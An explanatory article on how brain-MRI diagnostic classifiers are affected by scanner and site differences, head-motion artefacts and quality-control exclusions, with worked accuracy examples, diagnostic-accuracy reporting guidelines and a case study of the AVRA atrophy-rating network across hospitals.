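# Brain-scan classifiers across hospitals and scanners, and the effect of excluding poor-quality scans

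## Scanners, sites and quality checks

Brain-scan classifiers are programs that estimate from a brain image whether a person has a disorder such as Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease or depression. Researchers train them on scans with a known diagnosis and test them on scans not used in training. Most of those scans come from research cohorts, whose volunteers met set entry criteria and were scanned under a set protocol. Hospitals scan anyone who needs it, on whichever machine is available, and some of the images are blurred, cropped or faint. Quality control (QC) means checking scans by eye or with software and deciding which are good enough to use. Researchers usually do this before training or testing a classifier, so the reported accuracy covers only people whose scans passed.

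### From the scanner to a diagnosis

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner surrounds the head with a strong magnetic field, which lines up a small surplus of the hydrogen nuclei in the tissue. Radio pulses tip these nuclei out of line, and the scanner records the signal they give off as they recover. In a T1-weighted scan, the timing of the pulses makes brightness depend mainly on how fast the nuclei realign with the field. White matter appears bright, grey matter darker and the fluid around the brain nearly black. This contrast makes the scan well suited to measuring the size and shape of brain structures.

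The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study that began scanning volunteers in 2004, uses a typical research protocol. Researchers have trained many dementia classifiers on its images. *Design and validation of the ADNI MR protocol* (Arani, Borowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the settings for the study's current phase. The standard T1-weighted scan takes 5 minutes 12 seconds and produces a 3D image made of one-millimetre cubes, called voxels.

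Preprocessing then makes the scans of different people comparable. *Automatic quality control of brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images* (Bottani, Burgos and colleagues, 2021) applied a common set of steps to routine scans from 39 Paris hospitals. The software evened out gradual drifts in brightness, shifted, rotated and stretched each head to fit a standard template, rescaled the intensities and cropped away the background. Each processed scan was a block of 169 by 208 by 179 voxels, about 6.3 million numbers.

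Some classifiers work from features instead of those numbers. A program such as FreeSurfer outlines the brain's structures and measures their volumes and the thickness of the cortex, and the classifier receives only these measurements, perhaps a hundred in all. Other classifiers, mostly convolutional neural networks, learn their own patterns directly from the voxels. Both kinds produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into an answer. An error at one step can affect the steps after it. For example, if FreeSurfer draws the edge of the hippocampus (a memory structure that shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease) in the wrong place, the classifier receives the wrong volume.

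### One brain, many images

Most hospital magnets have a field strength of 1.5 or 3 tesla (T). The stronger field doubles the signal relative to noise (Jack, Arani and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of ADNI MRI*), and it also changes the tissues' recovery times, which alters the contrast between them. Manufacturers build different hardware and use different software to turn the signal into an image. Sequence settings, chiefly the timing and angle of the radio pulses and the voxel size, determine how sharply grey matter stands out from white. The head coil, which is the antenna around the head, produces a pattern of bright and dim regions that varies with its design. A radiologist may also order gadolinium, an injected contrast agent that brightens blood vessels and some damaged tissue by speeding up the recovery of nearby nuclei.

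Seehafer, Schmill and colleagues (2025), in *Volumetry of Selected Brain Regions*, scanned ten healthy young adults on four machines on the same day. Commercial software measured the left hippocampus at an average of 3.49 ml on a 1.5 T Philips, 3.61 ml on a 3 T Philips, 3.75 ml on a 1.5 T Siemens and 3.78 ml on a 3 T Siemens. Swapping head coils on the 3 T Siemens changed the average by only 0.01 ml. A patient who moved from the 1.5 T Philips to the 3 T Siemens between appointments would thus seem to have gained 8% in hippocampal volume, and a patient who moved the other way would seem to have lost nearly as much. The study cannot separate the effect of the magnet from that of the settings, because each machine used its own pulse timings and the 3 T Siemens used smaller voxels, though in a hospital both change when a patient changes scanners.

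A shared protocol reduces such differences but does not remove them. *Implementing ABCD studyⓇ MRI sequences for multi-site cohort studies* (2024) reports contrast-to-noise ratios between 2.12 and 3.81 for four scanners running sequences from the ABCD study, a large American project. Each scanner gave almost the same ratio when the team repeated the session. Some differences are too small to deserve attention. *Analysis of Factors Affecting Quality in Structural Magnetic Resonance Images* (2025) reports a statistically significant effect of scanner software version and protocol on image quality, but the average ratings all lay between 1.837 and 1.843.

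Scan quality is worse in everyday practice. In *Easy-to-use and easy-to-interpret quality control*, Buchert, Suppa and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated scans of one healthy man from 122 sessions on 96 scanners, in a collection that came mostly from private practices and small hospitals. They classed a session as poor if back-to-back scans gave unstable hippocampal volumes, and found one poor session for every 3.5 good ones. They had already discarded 22 of 527 scans after looking at them, because of weak contrast, uneven brightness or a field of view that cut off part of the head. Scanners and their settings caused these faults, not the man's movement.

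Gadolinium also changes the measurements. *The effect of gadolinium-based contrast-agents on automated brain atrophy measurements by FreeSurfer* compared scans of 22 people with multiple sclerosis from before and after the injection, and found grey matter volumes and cortical thickness 3.1 to 17.4% higher afterwards. The patients kept nearly the same ranking relative to one another, so gadolinium does little harm to a study in which everyone receives it. It is a bigger problem when only some patients do. In Paris, Bottani and colleagues found that gadolinium had been used in 41% of good scans and 76% of bad ones. Doctors often order it when they suspect a tumour or inflammation, so excluding bad scans probably also changes the mix of diseases in the remaining data.

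### What movement does

An MRI scanner spends several minutes filling in k-space, a table of spatial frequencies, and a computer then converts the whole table into an image. *Automated Detection of Motion Artefacts in MR Imaging Using Decision Forests* explains that the centre of k-space holds the gradual changes in brightness and the outer part holds the edges. Every entry contributes to every point of the image, so a nod halfway through the scan affects the whole image, because the table then describes a head in two positions. The result is an artefact, a feature of the image that comes from movement, equipment or processing rather than anatomy.

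*Deep Learning for Image Enhancement and Correction in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* gives a rule of thumb that movement causes blurring and ringing (fine ripples beside sharp edges) when the scanner is collecting the outer part of k-space, the spatial-frequency data from which the image is built, and ghosting (faint displaced copies of the head) when it is collecting the centre. Schauman, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) found a more complicated pattern in *An Exploration of Motion‐Sampling Interactions in 3D MRI for Neuroimaging*. They simulated head movements, then had volunteers in the scanner copy them by following a target on a monitor, and counted nine kinds of artefact. Blurring appeared when the scanner sampled the centre of k-space in more than one head position, and ringing appeared when an abrupt jump in position left a break in k-space. Damage was especially marked when the jump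 fell near the centre, so the same movement can ruin one scan but barely affect another, depending on when it happens.

Head movement during a scan can look like brain shrinkage, which is a problem for diagnosis. *Tourette syndrome research highlights 2015* summarises an experiment in which 12 healthy adults nodded, shook their heads or made up a movement of their own during scans. Apparent grey matter volume fell by roughly 0.7% for each millimetre per minute of movement, and an effect remained after the researchers excluded every scan that failed a strict quality check. Some groups also move more than others. Savalia, Agres and colleagues (2016), in *Motion‐related artifacts in structural brain images*, found that head movement increased with age among 266 healthy adults. Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix (2026), in *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI*, cite earlier work that found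 more movement in children and in people with autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or schizophrenia.

### Who decides that a scan is good enough

ADNI sends every scan to one laboratory at the Mayo Clinic. Software compares the scan's settings with the protocol, and trained analysts then check the images for artefacts, such as those from movement, for missing slices, and for coverage of the entire head. ADNI's *MRI Quality Control* describes a scale on which grades 1 to 3 are acceptable and grade 4 is unusable. SCAN, a related dementia imaging project that uses the same laboratory and scale, describes the grading as done "subjectively by trained image analysts". ADNI also lets researchers filter its images by grade, so two teams that both report results "on ADNI" may have used different quality cutoffs.

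The Paris team needed a stricter scheme. Two trained raters first rejected files that were not T1-weighted scans of a whole brain, such as truncated images, and then graded movement, contrast and noise from 0 to 2. Any grade of 2 made the scan bad, and any grade of 1 made it medium at best. The raters saw only the central slice in each of three directions, and when their grades differed, the team used the worse one. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.88 for outright rejection but only 0.68 for movement. In one dataset that Bricout and colleagues used, two neuroradiologists instead judged whether a scan was good enough for diagnosis. Software can also grade scans, but it has its own difficulties at unfamiliar sites.

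### Why ADNI is unlike a hospital

Before scanning any participant, an ADNI site must qualify its scanner by imaging a test object and a human volunteer and passing the Mayo laboratory's review. In its technical manual (2010), ADNI told sites to use that scanner for every later scan, and to rescan the participant if they didn't. Jack and colleagues count 60 certified scanners in the current phase.

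ADNI is just as selective about its participants. According to *Using Manifold Learning for Atlas Selection in Multi-Atlas Segmentation*, it first set out to recruit 800 adults aged 55 to 90, including about 200 healthy people, 400 with mild cognitive impairment and 200 with early Alzheimer's disease. Its first three phases excluded people with strokes in the cortex. A memory clinic cannot turn such patients away, and many of them have vascular damage, depression and dementia together. In the fourth phase, which began in 2023, ADNI aims for more racial and ethnic diversity and expects more vascular disease among participants.

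Of 17,525 T1-weighted scans in ADNI's first three phases, 17,141 (98%) passed quality control. ADNI's imaging team, answering a user's question, put quality failures even lower, at under 1% of scans (ADNI, 2024). In Paris, Bottani and colleagues rejected 26% of 5,500 images and graded 30% bad, 28% medium and 16% good. The two scales differ, and some of the Paris rejections were mislabelled files rather than spoiled scans, but about 40% of the proper T1-weighted images were still graded bad.

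Jack and colleagues warn that differences between scanners also persist in ADNI, despite its common protocol, and tell users to adjust for them. *FastSurfer-Based Brain Morphometry and Machine-Learning Classification Across the Alzheimer’s Disease Spectrum* (September 2026) used ADNI scans from three manufacturers and two field strengths, but included neither manufacturer nor field strength in its statistical models.

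### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a classifier runs on scans from 50 patients and 200 controls, with these invented results:

| Classifier's answer | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 40 | 30 |
| No disease | 10 | 170 |
| Total | 50 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients the classifier detects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of controls it correctly labels healthy, 170 of 200, or 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 82.5%. Plain accuracy is the share of all people classified correctly, 210 of 250, or 84%. A program that labeled everyone healthy would score 80% on plain accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as guessing.

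Unlike all of these figures, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the share of all possible patient-control pairs, 10,000 in this example, in which the patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a new scanner raised everybody's score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but more controls would cross the threshold and specificity would fall. A good AUC at a new hospital therefore does not prove that the old threshold still works there.

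### Shifts, shortcuts and test splits

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish the ways new data can differ from training data. Acquisition shift is a change in scanner, protocol or image quality. It alters P(X | Z), where Z is the true anatomy and X is the image, so the same brain produces a different image. Population shift is a change in the people scanned, and it alters P(Z). Castro and colleagues separately name changes in how common a disease is and in how it affects the anatomy, but between hospitals these tend to occur together with differences in age and ancestry, so "population shift" can cover them all.

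The two kinds of shift are hard to separate in practice. Garcia-Dias, Scarpazza and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroharmony*, pooled scans of 15,026 healthy people from 62 scanners. The relative volume of a region in the temporal lobe varied substantially from scanner to scanner, but so did people's ages, and some scanners had imaged only one sex.

Discarding noisy scans from the training data acts like acquisition shift, because the classifier is later used on a kind of image it never trained on. If the decision to discard a scan depends only on the image, P(disease | image) is the same in the remaining scans as in the full set. If it also depends on the diagnosis, for example because staff repeat a spoiled scan for patients but not for controls, the selection can create an association that does not exist in the full population.

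A site effect is a systematic difference between scans from different sites that the disease does not cause, and it can be too subtle to see. In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) used scans of 592 adults, half from a Cambridge study and half from UK Biobank. The two groups were matched for age and sex, and both studies had used 3 T Siemens scanners with similar settings. Even after careful preprocessing, a classifier identified which study a scan came from with at least 97% accuracy. The team then trained classifiers to tell women from men. Accuracy was 80% when both sexes were equally represented at each site, but rose to 99% when all the women came from Cambridge and all the men from UK Biobank, because the classifier could then infer sex from scanner differences. A cue that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of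 what the label describes is called a shortcut. A dementia classifier could use the same shortcut if most of the patients in its training data came from one hospital and most of the controls from another.

A mixed-site split, in which scans from the same site appear in both training and test data, cannot expose a shortcut of this kind because the cue works equally well in the test. An unseen-site test removes the cue by using only sites that contributed no training scans. In the balanced data, the mixed-site result of 80% fell to 74% when the classifier was trained on Cambridge and tested on UK Biobank, and to 62% in the other direction. Those figures come from scans that preprocessing had stretched to a common brain size. When Glocker and colleagues preserved brain size, which differs between the sexes, the mixed-site result was 83% and the unseen-site results were 81% and 78%. Classifiers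 work better at new sites when the biological signal is strong, but many brain disorders leave only a weak one. Harmonisation, the adjustment of images or measurements to reduce site effects, is meant to close the gap between mixed-site and unseen-site results.

Poor scans can be excluded from training, testing or clinical use. A developer may leave them out of training in the hope that the classifier learns more from cleaner examples, but it may then fail on blurred scans. An evaluator may leave them out of testing, which can make the test easier but does not change the classifier. A hospital may choose not to run the classifier on a poor scan, in which case the patient needs another scan or a diagnosis by other means.

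## How leaving scans out changes measured accuracy

Quality control splits the eligible scans into those an evaluator keeps and those the evaluator excludes. A classifier's accuracy on all of them is the average of its accuracy on the two parts, weighted by their size:

accuracy on all scans = coverage × accuracy on kept scans + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on excluded scans

Coverage is the share of all eligible scans on which the evaluator scores the classifier. Suppose raters grade 200 of a hospital's 1,000 eligible scans as poor. The classifier is right on 90% of the 800 good scans (720 scans) and 60% of the 200 poor ones (120 scans), so its accuracy on all scans is 840 out of 1,000, or 84%. An evaluator who drops the poor scans will report 90% accuracy for the same classifier, at 80% coverage.

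Excluding scans changes measured accuracy by (1 − coverage) × (accuracy on kept scans − accuracy on excluded scans), where coverage is the share of scans kept. For example, if 20% of scans are excluded and the classifier is 30 percentage points less accurate on them than on the rest, measured accuracy rises by 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points. Exclusion raises measured accuracy only if the classifier does worse on the excluded scans. If it does equally well on both groups, exclusion only makes the test set smaller.

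### If nobody scores the excluded scans

Evaluators often don't run the classifier on the scans they exclude, so the last term of the formula is unknown. In the 1,000-scan example, the classifier might be wrong on all 200 poor scans or right on all of them, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. The width of this range always equals the share of scans excluded. ADNI accepted 98% of the T1-weighted scans in its first three phases, so a classifier with 90% accuracy on those would have between 88.2% and 90.2% accuracy on the full set. In the Paris hospitals, raters graded about 40% of the proper T1-weighted images bad. A classifier with 90% accuracy on the remaining 60% would have between 54% and 94% accuracy on the full set.

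An evaluator could narrow the range by assuming that the classifier gets at least half of the poor scans right. That would raise the lower end in the 1,000-scan example from 72% to 82%. But the assumption can fail, because head movement makes healthy brains look shrunken. If most of the poor scans came from healthy controls who moved, a dementia classifier could get most of them wrong.

It is usually easy to replace the range with a number by running the classifier on the excluded scans and reporting the result separately. Most classifiers produce a score for any image that gets through preprocessing, however blurred. Only files that preprocessing cannot handle, such as badly truncated images, have to remain unscored.

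The formula also works for sensitivity if all its terms, including coverage, are calculated from patients only, and for specificity if they are calculated from controls only. The formula does not work for the AUC, which compares patient-control pairs. If 80% of patients and 80% of controls have good scans, only 64% of the pairs consist of two good scans. Most of the other pairs match a good scan with a poor one, and if poor quality pushes scores up or down, it distorts how these mixed pairs are ranked. The AUC on kept scans does not measure this effect because it leaves those pairs out.

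### When poor quality points to the diagnosis

So far exclusion has made a classifier look better than it is. It can also do the reverse, if patients have more poor scans than controls. Take 500 patients, 40% of them with poor scans, and 500 controls, 10% of them with poor scans:

| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Poor scan | 200 | 50 |
| Good scan | 300 | 450 |

A rule that classifies everyone with a poor scan as a patient, and everyone else as healthy, correctly identifies 200 of the 500 patients and 450 of the 500 controls. It has a sensitivity of 40%, a specificity of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 65%, although it uses no information about disease. Once the evaluator removes the poor scans, the rule classifies everyone as healthy. Sensitivity falls to zero, specificity rises to 100% and balanced accuracy falls to 50%. Plain accuracy falls only from 65% to 60%, because controls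 now outnumber patients.

A neural network can learn to use blur as a cue if blur is more common among the patients in its training data. Image quality predicted the diagnosis in one collection of dementia scans from Paris hospitals. The problem also arises in heart ultrasound. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a study in which the weight of the aortic valve, which increases as calcium builds up, was related to whether the image could be read.

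The best argument for excluding poor scans from the test set is that a classifier can't score well by recognising bad scans if patients and controls all have clear ones. A result far above chance is then better evidence that it has found some sign of the disease. It is also reasonable to test a method under good conditions first, because a classifier that fails on clear scans is unlikely to be worth a trial in a busy hospital.

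A test set limited to scans that pass a strict quality check still can't show how the classifier would perform in use. It omits the scans on which the classifier may do worst, and probably also some kinds of patient, since scan quality varies with age, diagnosis and the reason for the scan. It also doesn't remove every shortcut, because some effects of movement and of the scanner remain in scans that pass. A classifier that learned to treat blur as a sign of disease will still do so when a hospital gives it blurred scans.

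Evaluators can test for a quality shortcut without discarding any scans by calculating balanced accuracy separately for each quality grade. In the table, the rule labels everyone with a good scan healthy and everyone with a poor scan a patient. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 50% within each grade, and the 65% came entirely from mixing the two.

Separate results for good and poor scans also expose a failure that comparing results with and without the poor scans can miss. Suppose a classifier has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the good scans in the table but labels everyone with a poor scan a patient. On all 1,000 scans, it detects 440 patients (88%) and clears 360 controls (72%), for a balanced accuracy of 80%. On the good scans alone, balanced accuracy is also 80%. An evaluator who saw only those two figures might conclude that scan quality doesn't matter, but the classifier can't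 tell patients from controls on the poor scans, which make up a quarter of the total. The figures match because the accuracy it loses by misreading anatomy in poor scans happens to equal the accuracy it gains by treating poor quality as a sign of illness.

The weakness of this approach is that some groups are small. The table has only 50 controls with poor scans, and a real study may have five. Another option is reweighting, which gives more weight to included people who resemble the excluded ones. Researchers have tried this for children excluded because they moved during the scan.

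### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows the error rate at every possible quality cutoff, whereas a single accuracy figure covers only one. The evaluator ranks the scans from best to worst quality, accepts them in that order, and plots the error rate among accepted scans (the "risk") against the share accepted (the "coverage"). At 100% coverage, the risk is the error rate on the full test set.

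In the 1,000-scan example, the classifier makes 160 errors, 80 on good scans and 80 on poor ones. The table gives the error rate among the accepted scans under three ways of choosing which scans to drop.

| Coverage | Drop poor scans first | Drop scans at random | Drop the classifier's errors first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 90% | 13.3% | 16% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 10% | 16% | 0% |

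Dropping scans at random leaves the error rate unchanged, apart from chance variation. Dropping exactly the scans the classifier gets wrong would give the best possible result, though no real system could do this. Dropping scans by quality grade works better than dropping them at random. It still falls far short of the best possible result, because the classifier would have gotten 120 of the 200 removed scans right. Below 80% coverage, the error rate would stay at 10% unless raters could make finer distinctions among the good scans.

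Scans can be ranked by the classifier's confidence instead of image quality. Classifiers that decline uncertain scans do this, and the same plot shows how well it works.

The curve also helps in comparing studies. Suppose one team reports 92% accuracy after accepting 60% of scans, and another reports 88% after accepting 95%. The first classifier correctly classified 55% of all eligible scans, and the second 84%. The second isn't necessarily better, because the first might do equally well if it were run on more scans. A fair comparison would test both at the same coverage on the same set of eligible scans.

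A single curve for everyone can hide that one group loses more scans than another. In the example with 500 patients and 500 controls, removing the poor scans leaves an overall coverage of 75%, but coverage is 90% for controls and only 60% for patients. Separate curves for the two groups would show this difference. Each curve also describes only one trained classifier. If developers remove poor scans from the training data, they produce a different classifier, and they need to test both versions on the same full set of scans to find out whether the removal helped.

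### Counting unreadable tests

Researchers who study other medical tests faced this problem long before brain-scan classifiers existed. They usually summarise a study in a 2×2 table of test result (positive or negative) against disease (present or absent), which has no cell for unreadable results. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, a guide to reporting such studies, notes that for some tests up to 40% of results are neither positive nor negative.

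Intention-to-diagnose analysis keeps everyone who was due to have the test in the calculation, adding a third row for unreadable results to make a 3×2 table. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a methods review, gives the usual rule, which counts every unreadable result as an error. It is a false negative if the person has the disease and a false positive if they do not.

A team in Berlin studied how leaving out unreadable scans changes the measured accuracy of coronary CT angiography, an X-ray scan that looks for narrowed heart arteries. Doctors can check its results against conventional angiography, in which they thread a tube into the arteries. Schütz, Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey published the work in the *BMJ* in 2012, and Schütz (2013) summarises it in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*. The team found 120 eligible studies,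 which handled unreadable scans in very different ways. Only 26, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to calculate accuracy both with and without those scans.

When the team counted unreadable scans instead of leaving them out, pooled sensitivity fell from 98.2% to 92.7%, so the scan appeared to miss about 7% of people with narrowed arteries rather than about 2%. The AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.93. The positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a positive result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it, fell from 9.1 to 4.4.

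Schütz concluded that the lower figures more realistically reflect the test's value in practice. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) disagreed in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*. They argued that dropping unreadable results does not bias sensitivity or specificity if, among people with the same disease status, whether a result is unreadable is unrelated to what the test would have shown. For example, if a laboratory accidentally contaminates one urine sample in ten, the other nine still give a fair estimate of how often the test detects disease. Counting the spoiled samples as errors would make the test look worse than it is.

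Ma and colleagues simulated 5,000 meta-analyses of a test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in which one result in ten was unreadable, whether or not the patient had the disease. Excluding the unreadable results gave almost exactly the true sensitivity and specificity, while intention-to-diagnose analysis underestimated sensitivity by 12.6% and specificity by 11.9%. When they reanalysed the 26 coronary studies, specificity was 87.4% without the unreadable scans and 76.2% under intention-to-diagnose, and they considered the higher figure closer to the truth.

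Even under their assumption, if unreadable results are more common among patients than healthy people, or the reverse, excluding them changes the apparent frequency of the disease. That distorts the positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who really have the disease. In simulations where twice as many results were unreadable among healthy people as among patients, exclusion overstated the frequency of the disease by 9.6% and the positive predictive value by 3.1%. Ma and colleagues say that the size and direction of the bias are hard to predict if being unreadable is related to what the test would have shown.

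Their assumption is doubtful for coronary scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that calcium in the artery wall makes these scans hard to read, and that a doctor who had to read a heavily calcified artery would probably make more mistakes than usual. The assumption is also doubtful for brain scans, because the movement that spoils an image can also make a healthy brain look diseased. Controls whose scans fail the quality check are then more likely than other controls to get a false positive, so specificity measured on the kept scans will be too high.

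A brain-scan classifier usually gives a score even for a poor scan, so researchers can check its accuracy on poor scans directly. They have to make an assumption about an unreadable coronary scan, because it gives no result. In the 1,000-scan example, the classifier is right on 60% of poor scans. If the hospital uses the classifier on every scan, the relevant accuracy is 84%. If it withholds the answer for poor scans, intention-to-diagnose analysis gives 72%, the bottom of the range calculated earlier. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography in patients with stable chest pain*, a 2019 meta-analysis that used the same rule, describes it as a "worst case scenario".

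Whether a missing answer should count as an error depends on what happens to the patient next. Ma and colleagues accept that researchers can ignore unreadable results if they repeat the test for those people. Suppose 150 of the 200 people with poor scans return for a good one, and the classifier is as accurate for them as for everybody else. It would then classify 855 of the 1,000 people correctly and 95 wrongly, and give no answer for 50. The figure of 150 may be optimistic, because someone who could not lie still for the first scan may not manage it for the second.

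Often the patient goes on to another test instead. Shinkins and colleagues illustrate this with a bladder cancer study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract. About 15% of the results were inconclusive, meaning that the images were adequate but the findings were not clearly positive or negative. Accuracy was 99% without those results, but correct answers made up 84% of all results, a share that Shinkins and colleagues call "effectiveness". When the scan is meant to replace the usual first examination, they recommend counting inconclusive scans as positive, since those patients would need a further examination anyway. With those scans counted as positive, sensitivity was 95%, specificity was 83%, and the positive predictive value fell from 99% to 58%. Borderline classifier scores could also be counted as positive if the hospital sends those patients for more tests.

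The effect can be large in people who are hard to scan. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography in Ruling Out Significant Coronary Artery Disease* (2025) examined candidates for a replacement heart valve, and doctors could not evaluate 78 of 285 vessels. Accuracy was 87% without those vessels and 66% with them. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, was 95% either way, so the scan was still useful for ruling out disease in the vessels doctors could evaluate.

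Coverage also changes with equipment. In *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing for the diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease*, a 2024 meta-analysis, most of the unreadable results came from studies that used older CT scanners with fewer than 64 detector rows. A coverage figure from one hospital, like an accuracy figure, may therefore not apply at another.

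### What authors have to report

*QUADAS-2* (2011) is a tool for reviewers to judge the risk of bias in published accuracy studies, so it does not directly bind the researchers who run those studies. Two of its questions concern missing scans: whether the study avoided inappropriate exclusions, and whether the analysis included all patients. Its guidance warns of possible bias whenever the number of people enrolled differs from the number in the 2×2 table.

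According to the guidance, leaving out people who are difficult to diagnose can also make a test look too accurate. In a review of a blood test for rheumatoid arthritis, sensitivity was higher in studies of people with confirmed diagnoses than in studies that included people with only suspected disease. Leaving out obvious cases can make a test look less accurate. A classifier study that compares people with clear-cut dementia to people in excellent health, and then drops the poor scans, may have removed difficult cases at both steps.

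A revised version, *QUADAS-3*, came out in February 2026. Reviewers now assess each accuracy estimate separately rather than the study as a whole. If a study reports 84% on all scans and 90% on good ones, they can judge the two figures differently. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers also start by defining the ideal accuracy trial for their question, so they can compare the study's exclusions with that trial.

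The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers must report when they develop or evaluate a model that predicts a diagnosis or a future outcome. They must describe their quality checks and say whether these were similar across social and demographic groups. They must also give reasons for omitting any data and show how participants moved through the study, including how many had the condition and how many did not. The glossary adds that test data should represent the people for whom the model is intended.

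TRIPOD+AI also requires authors to describe how users should assess and handle poor-quality input in clinical use, but only in studies that develop a model. A team that tests an existing classifier at a new hospital, where poor scans may be far more common, does not have to address this.

The other document, STARD-AI, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. More than 240 people helped develop it from an earlier guideline, STARD 2015 (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires authors to list their inclusion and exclusion criteria, for both participants and data, in the order they applied them. The distinction between participants and data matters for brain scans because a person can meet every criterion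 for entering a study and still be left out of the results when a rater rejects the image. Authors must also explain how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, provide a diagram of the flow of participants, and report the technical characteristics of the training and test sets.

Under the original STARD guideline, authors were supposed to report uninterpretable and indeterminate results. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 reviews covering 1,156 accuracy studies and found that only 35% of the studies had done so adequately. The share ranged from 0% to 66% between reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the rule differently.

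Neither TRIPOD+AI nor STARD-AI requires authors to run the classifier on the images they excluded. In the 1,000-scan example, a team could follow both and still report only the 90% accuracy. But it would have to disclose that it excluded 200 scans, and a reader could work out that accuracy on the full set is between 72% and 92%.

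## Atrophy rating from research cohorts to memory clinics

AVRA (Automatic Visual Ratings of Atrophy) is a neural network that estimates how a neuroradiologist would score shrinkage around the hippocampus, but it does not diagnose disease. In *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) trained 12 versions of it on different mixtures of research and hospital scans. They compared the networks' scores with those that one experienced neuroradiologist had given to 3,117 scans, so differences between raters could not explain differences between hospitals.

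### A score for anatomy

The medial temporal atrophy scale dates from 1992, when Scheltens and colleagues showed that raters could use it to tell Alzheimer's patients from controls (*Congruency between publicly available pictorial displays of medial temporal lobe atrophy*). Raters score each side of the brain from 0 to 4. *Generation of high-resolution MPRAGE-like images from 3D head MRI localizer* defines 0 as normal, 1 as widening of the choroid fissure (a cleft beside the hippocampus), 2 as further widening with expansion of the neighbouring fluid space, 3 as clear loss of hippocampal volume, and 4 as end-stage atrophy. Doctors most often treat an average score of 2 or more as abnormal in patients under 75, and 3 or more in older patients.

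*AVRA* (Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) describes how the network rates a scan. Software first rotates and shifts the image to put the head in a standard position and rescales the brightness. The network then processes 22 slices around the hippocampus one at a time, carrying forward information from earlier slices, and produces a number such as 2.4. The team rounded this number to compare it with the radiologist's whole-number grade.

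The consistency of human raters limits how well such a network can do. When the radiologist rescored 244 scans up to 16 months later, she gave the same grade 76% of the time on the left side and 70% on the right. Her weighted kappa with herself (1 is perfect) was 0.83 on the left and 0.79 on the right. Two different radiologists typically reach 0.6 to 0.8. The version of kappa used to test AVRA across hospitals penalises an error of two grades twice as much as an error of one.

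Scoring anatomy instead of diagnosis helps to separate acquisition shift from population shift. Dementia with Lewy bodies, a disease in which abnormal protein collects in nerve cells, can shrink the brain in ways similar to Alzheimer's disease. A classifier trained to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people would therefore probably label many patients with Lewy body dementia as having Alzheimer's, even if the scanner were identical. The atrophy score avoids this problem because the same shrinkage of the hippocampus gets the same grade whatever disease caused it. If AVRA agrees less well with the radiologist at a new hospital, the scanner is therefore a more likely explanation than the mix of diseases.

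The separation is imperfect because AVRA makes larger errors at some grades than at others, so a hospital whose patients have more severe atrophy can have lower agreement for that reason alone. The radiologist also scores from the image, so those scores may be less consistent when the image is poor.

### Four steps away from the training data

The first test used 398 ADNI scans held back from training. The second used 122 scored scans, all from Alzheimer's patients, from AddNeuroMed, a research cohort from six European sites whose protocols were designed to match ADNI's. The third used 384 scans from the memory clinic at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, taken on five models of Siemens scanner with widely varying settings. Most of these patients had Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems, and 37 had frontotemporal dementia.

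The last set was the least like ADNI. It contained 645 routine scans from 12 European sites in a consortium that studies dementia with Lewy bodies. Many patients had that disease, and others had Alzheimer's disease or Parkinson's disease with dementia. Two of the sites had each used one protocol on one 3 T scanner, a Philips at one site and a Siemens at the other, so the team also reported those sites' results separately.

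The table shows how a version trained only on ADNI performed. The first two columns of results combine the predictions of five networks. The last column comes from the journal version of the paper, in which Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2020) scored each of the five networks separately and averaged the scores.

| Test set | Scans | Kappa, combined | Accuracy, combined | Kappa, single networks |
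|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, held back | 398 | 0.70 | 68% | 0.67 |
| AddNeuroMed | 122 | 0.72 | 72% | 0.66 |
| Swedish clinic | 384 | 0.65 | 66% | 0.62 |
| 12 European sites | 645 | 0.61 | 63% | 0.58 |
| Philips centre only | 101 | 0.34 | 49% | 0.30 |
| Siemens centre only | 165 | 0.67 | 65% | 0.64 |

AVRA's agreement with radiologists fell little, if at all, on AddNeuroMed. The dataset counts as external because none of its sites contributed training scans, but its protocols were so similar to ADNI's that it barely tested how well the network handles unfamiliar images. Agreement fell at the Swedish clinic and fell further across the 12 European sites, but it stayed within the range of agreement between two radiologists.

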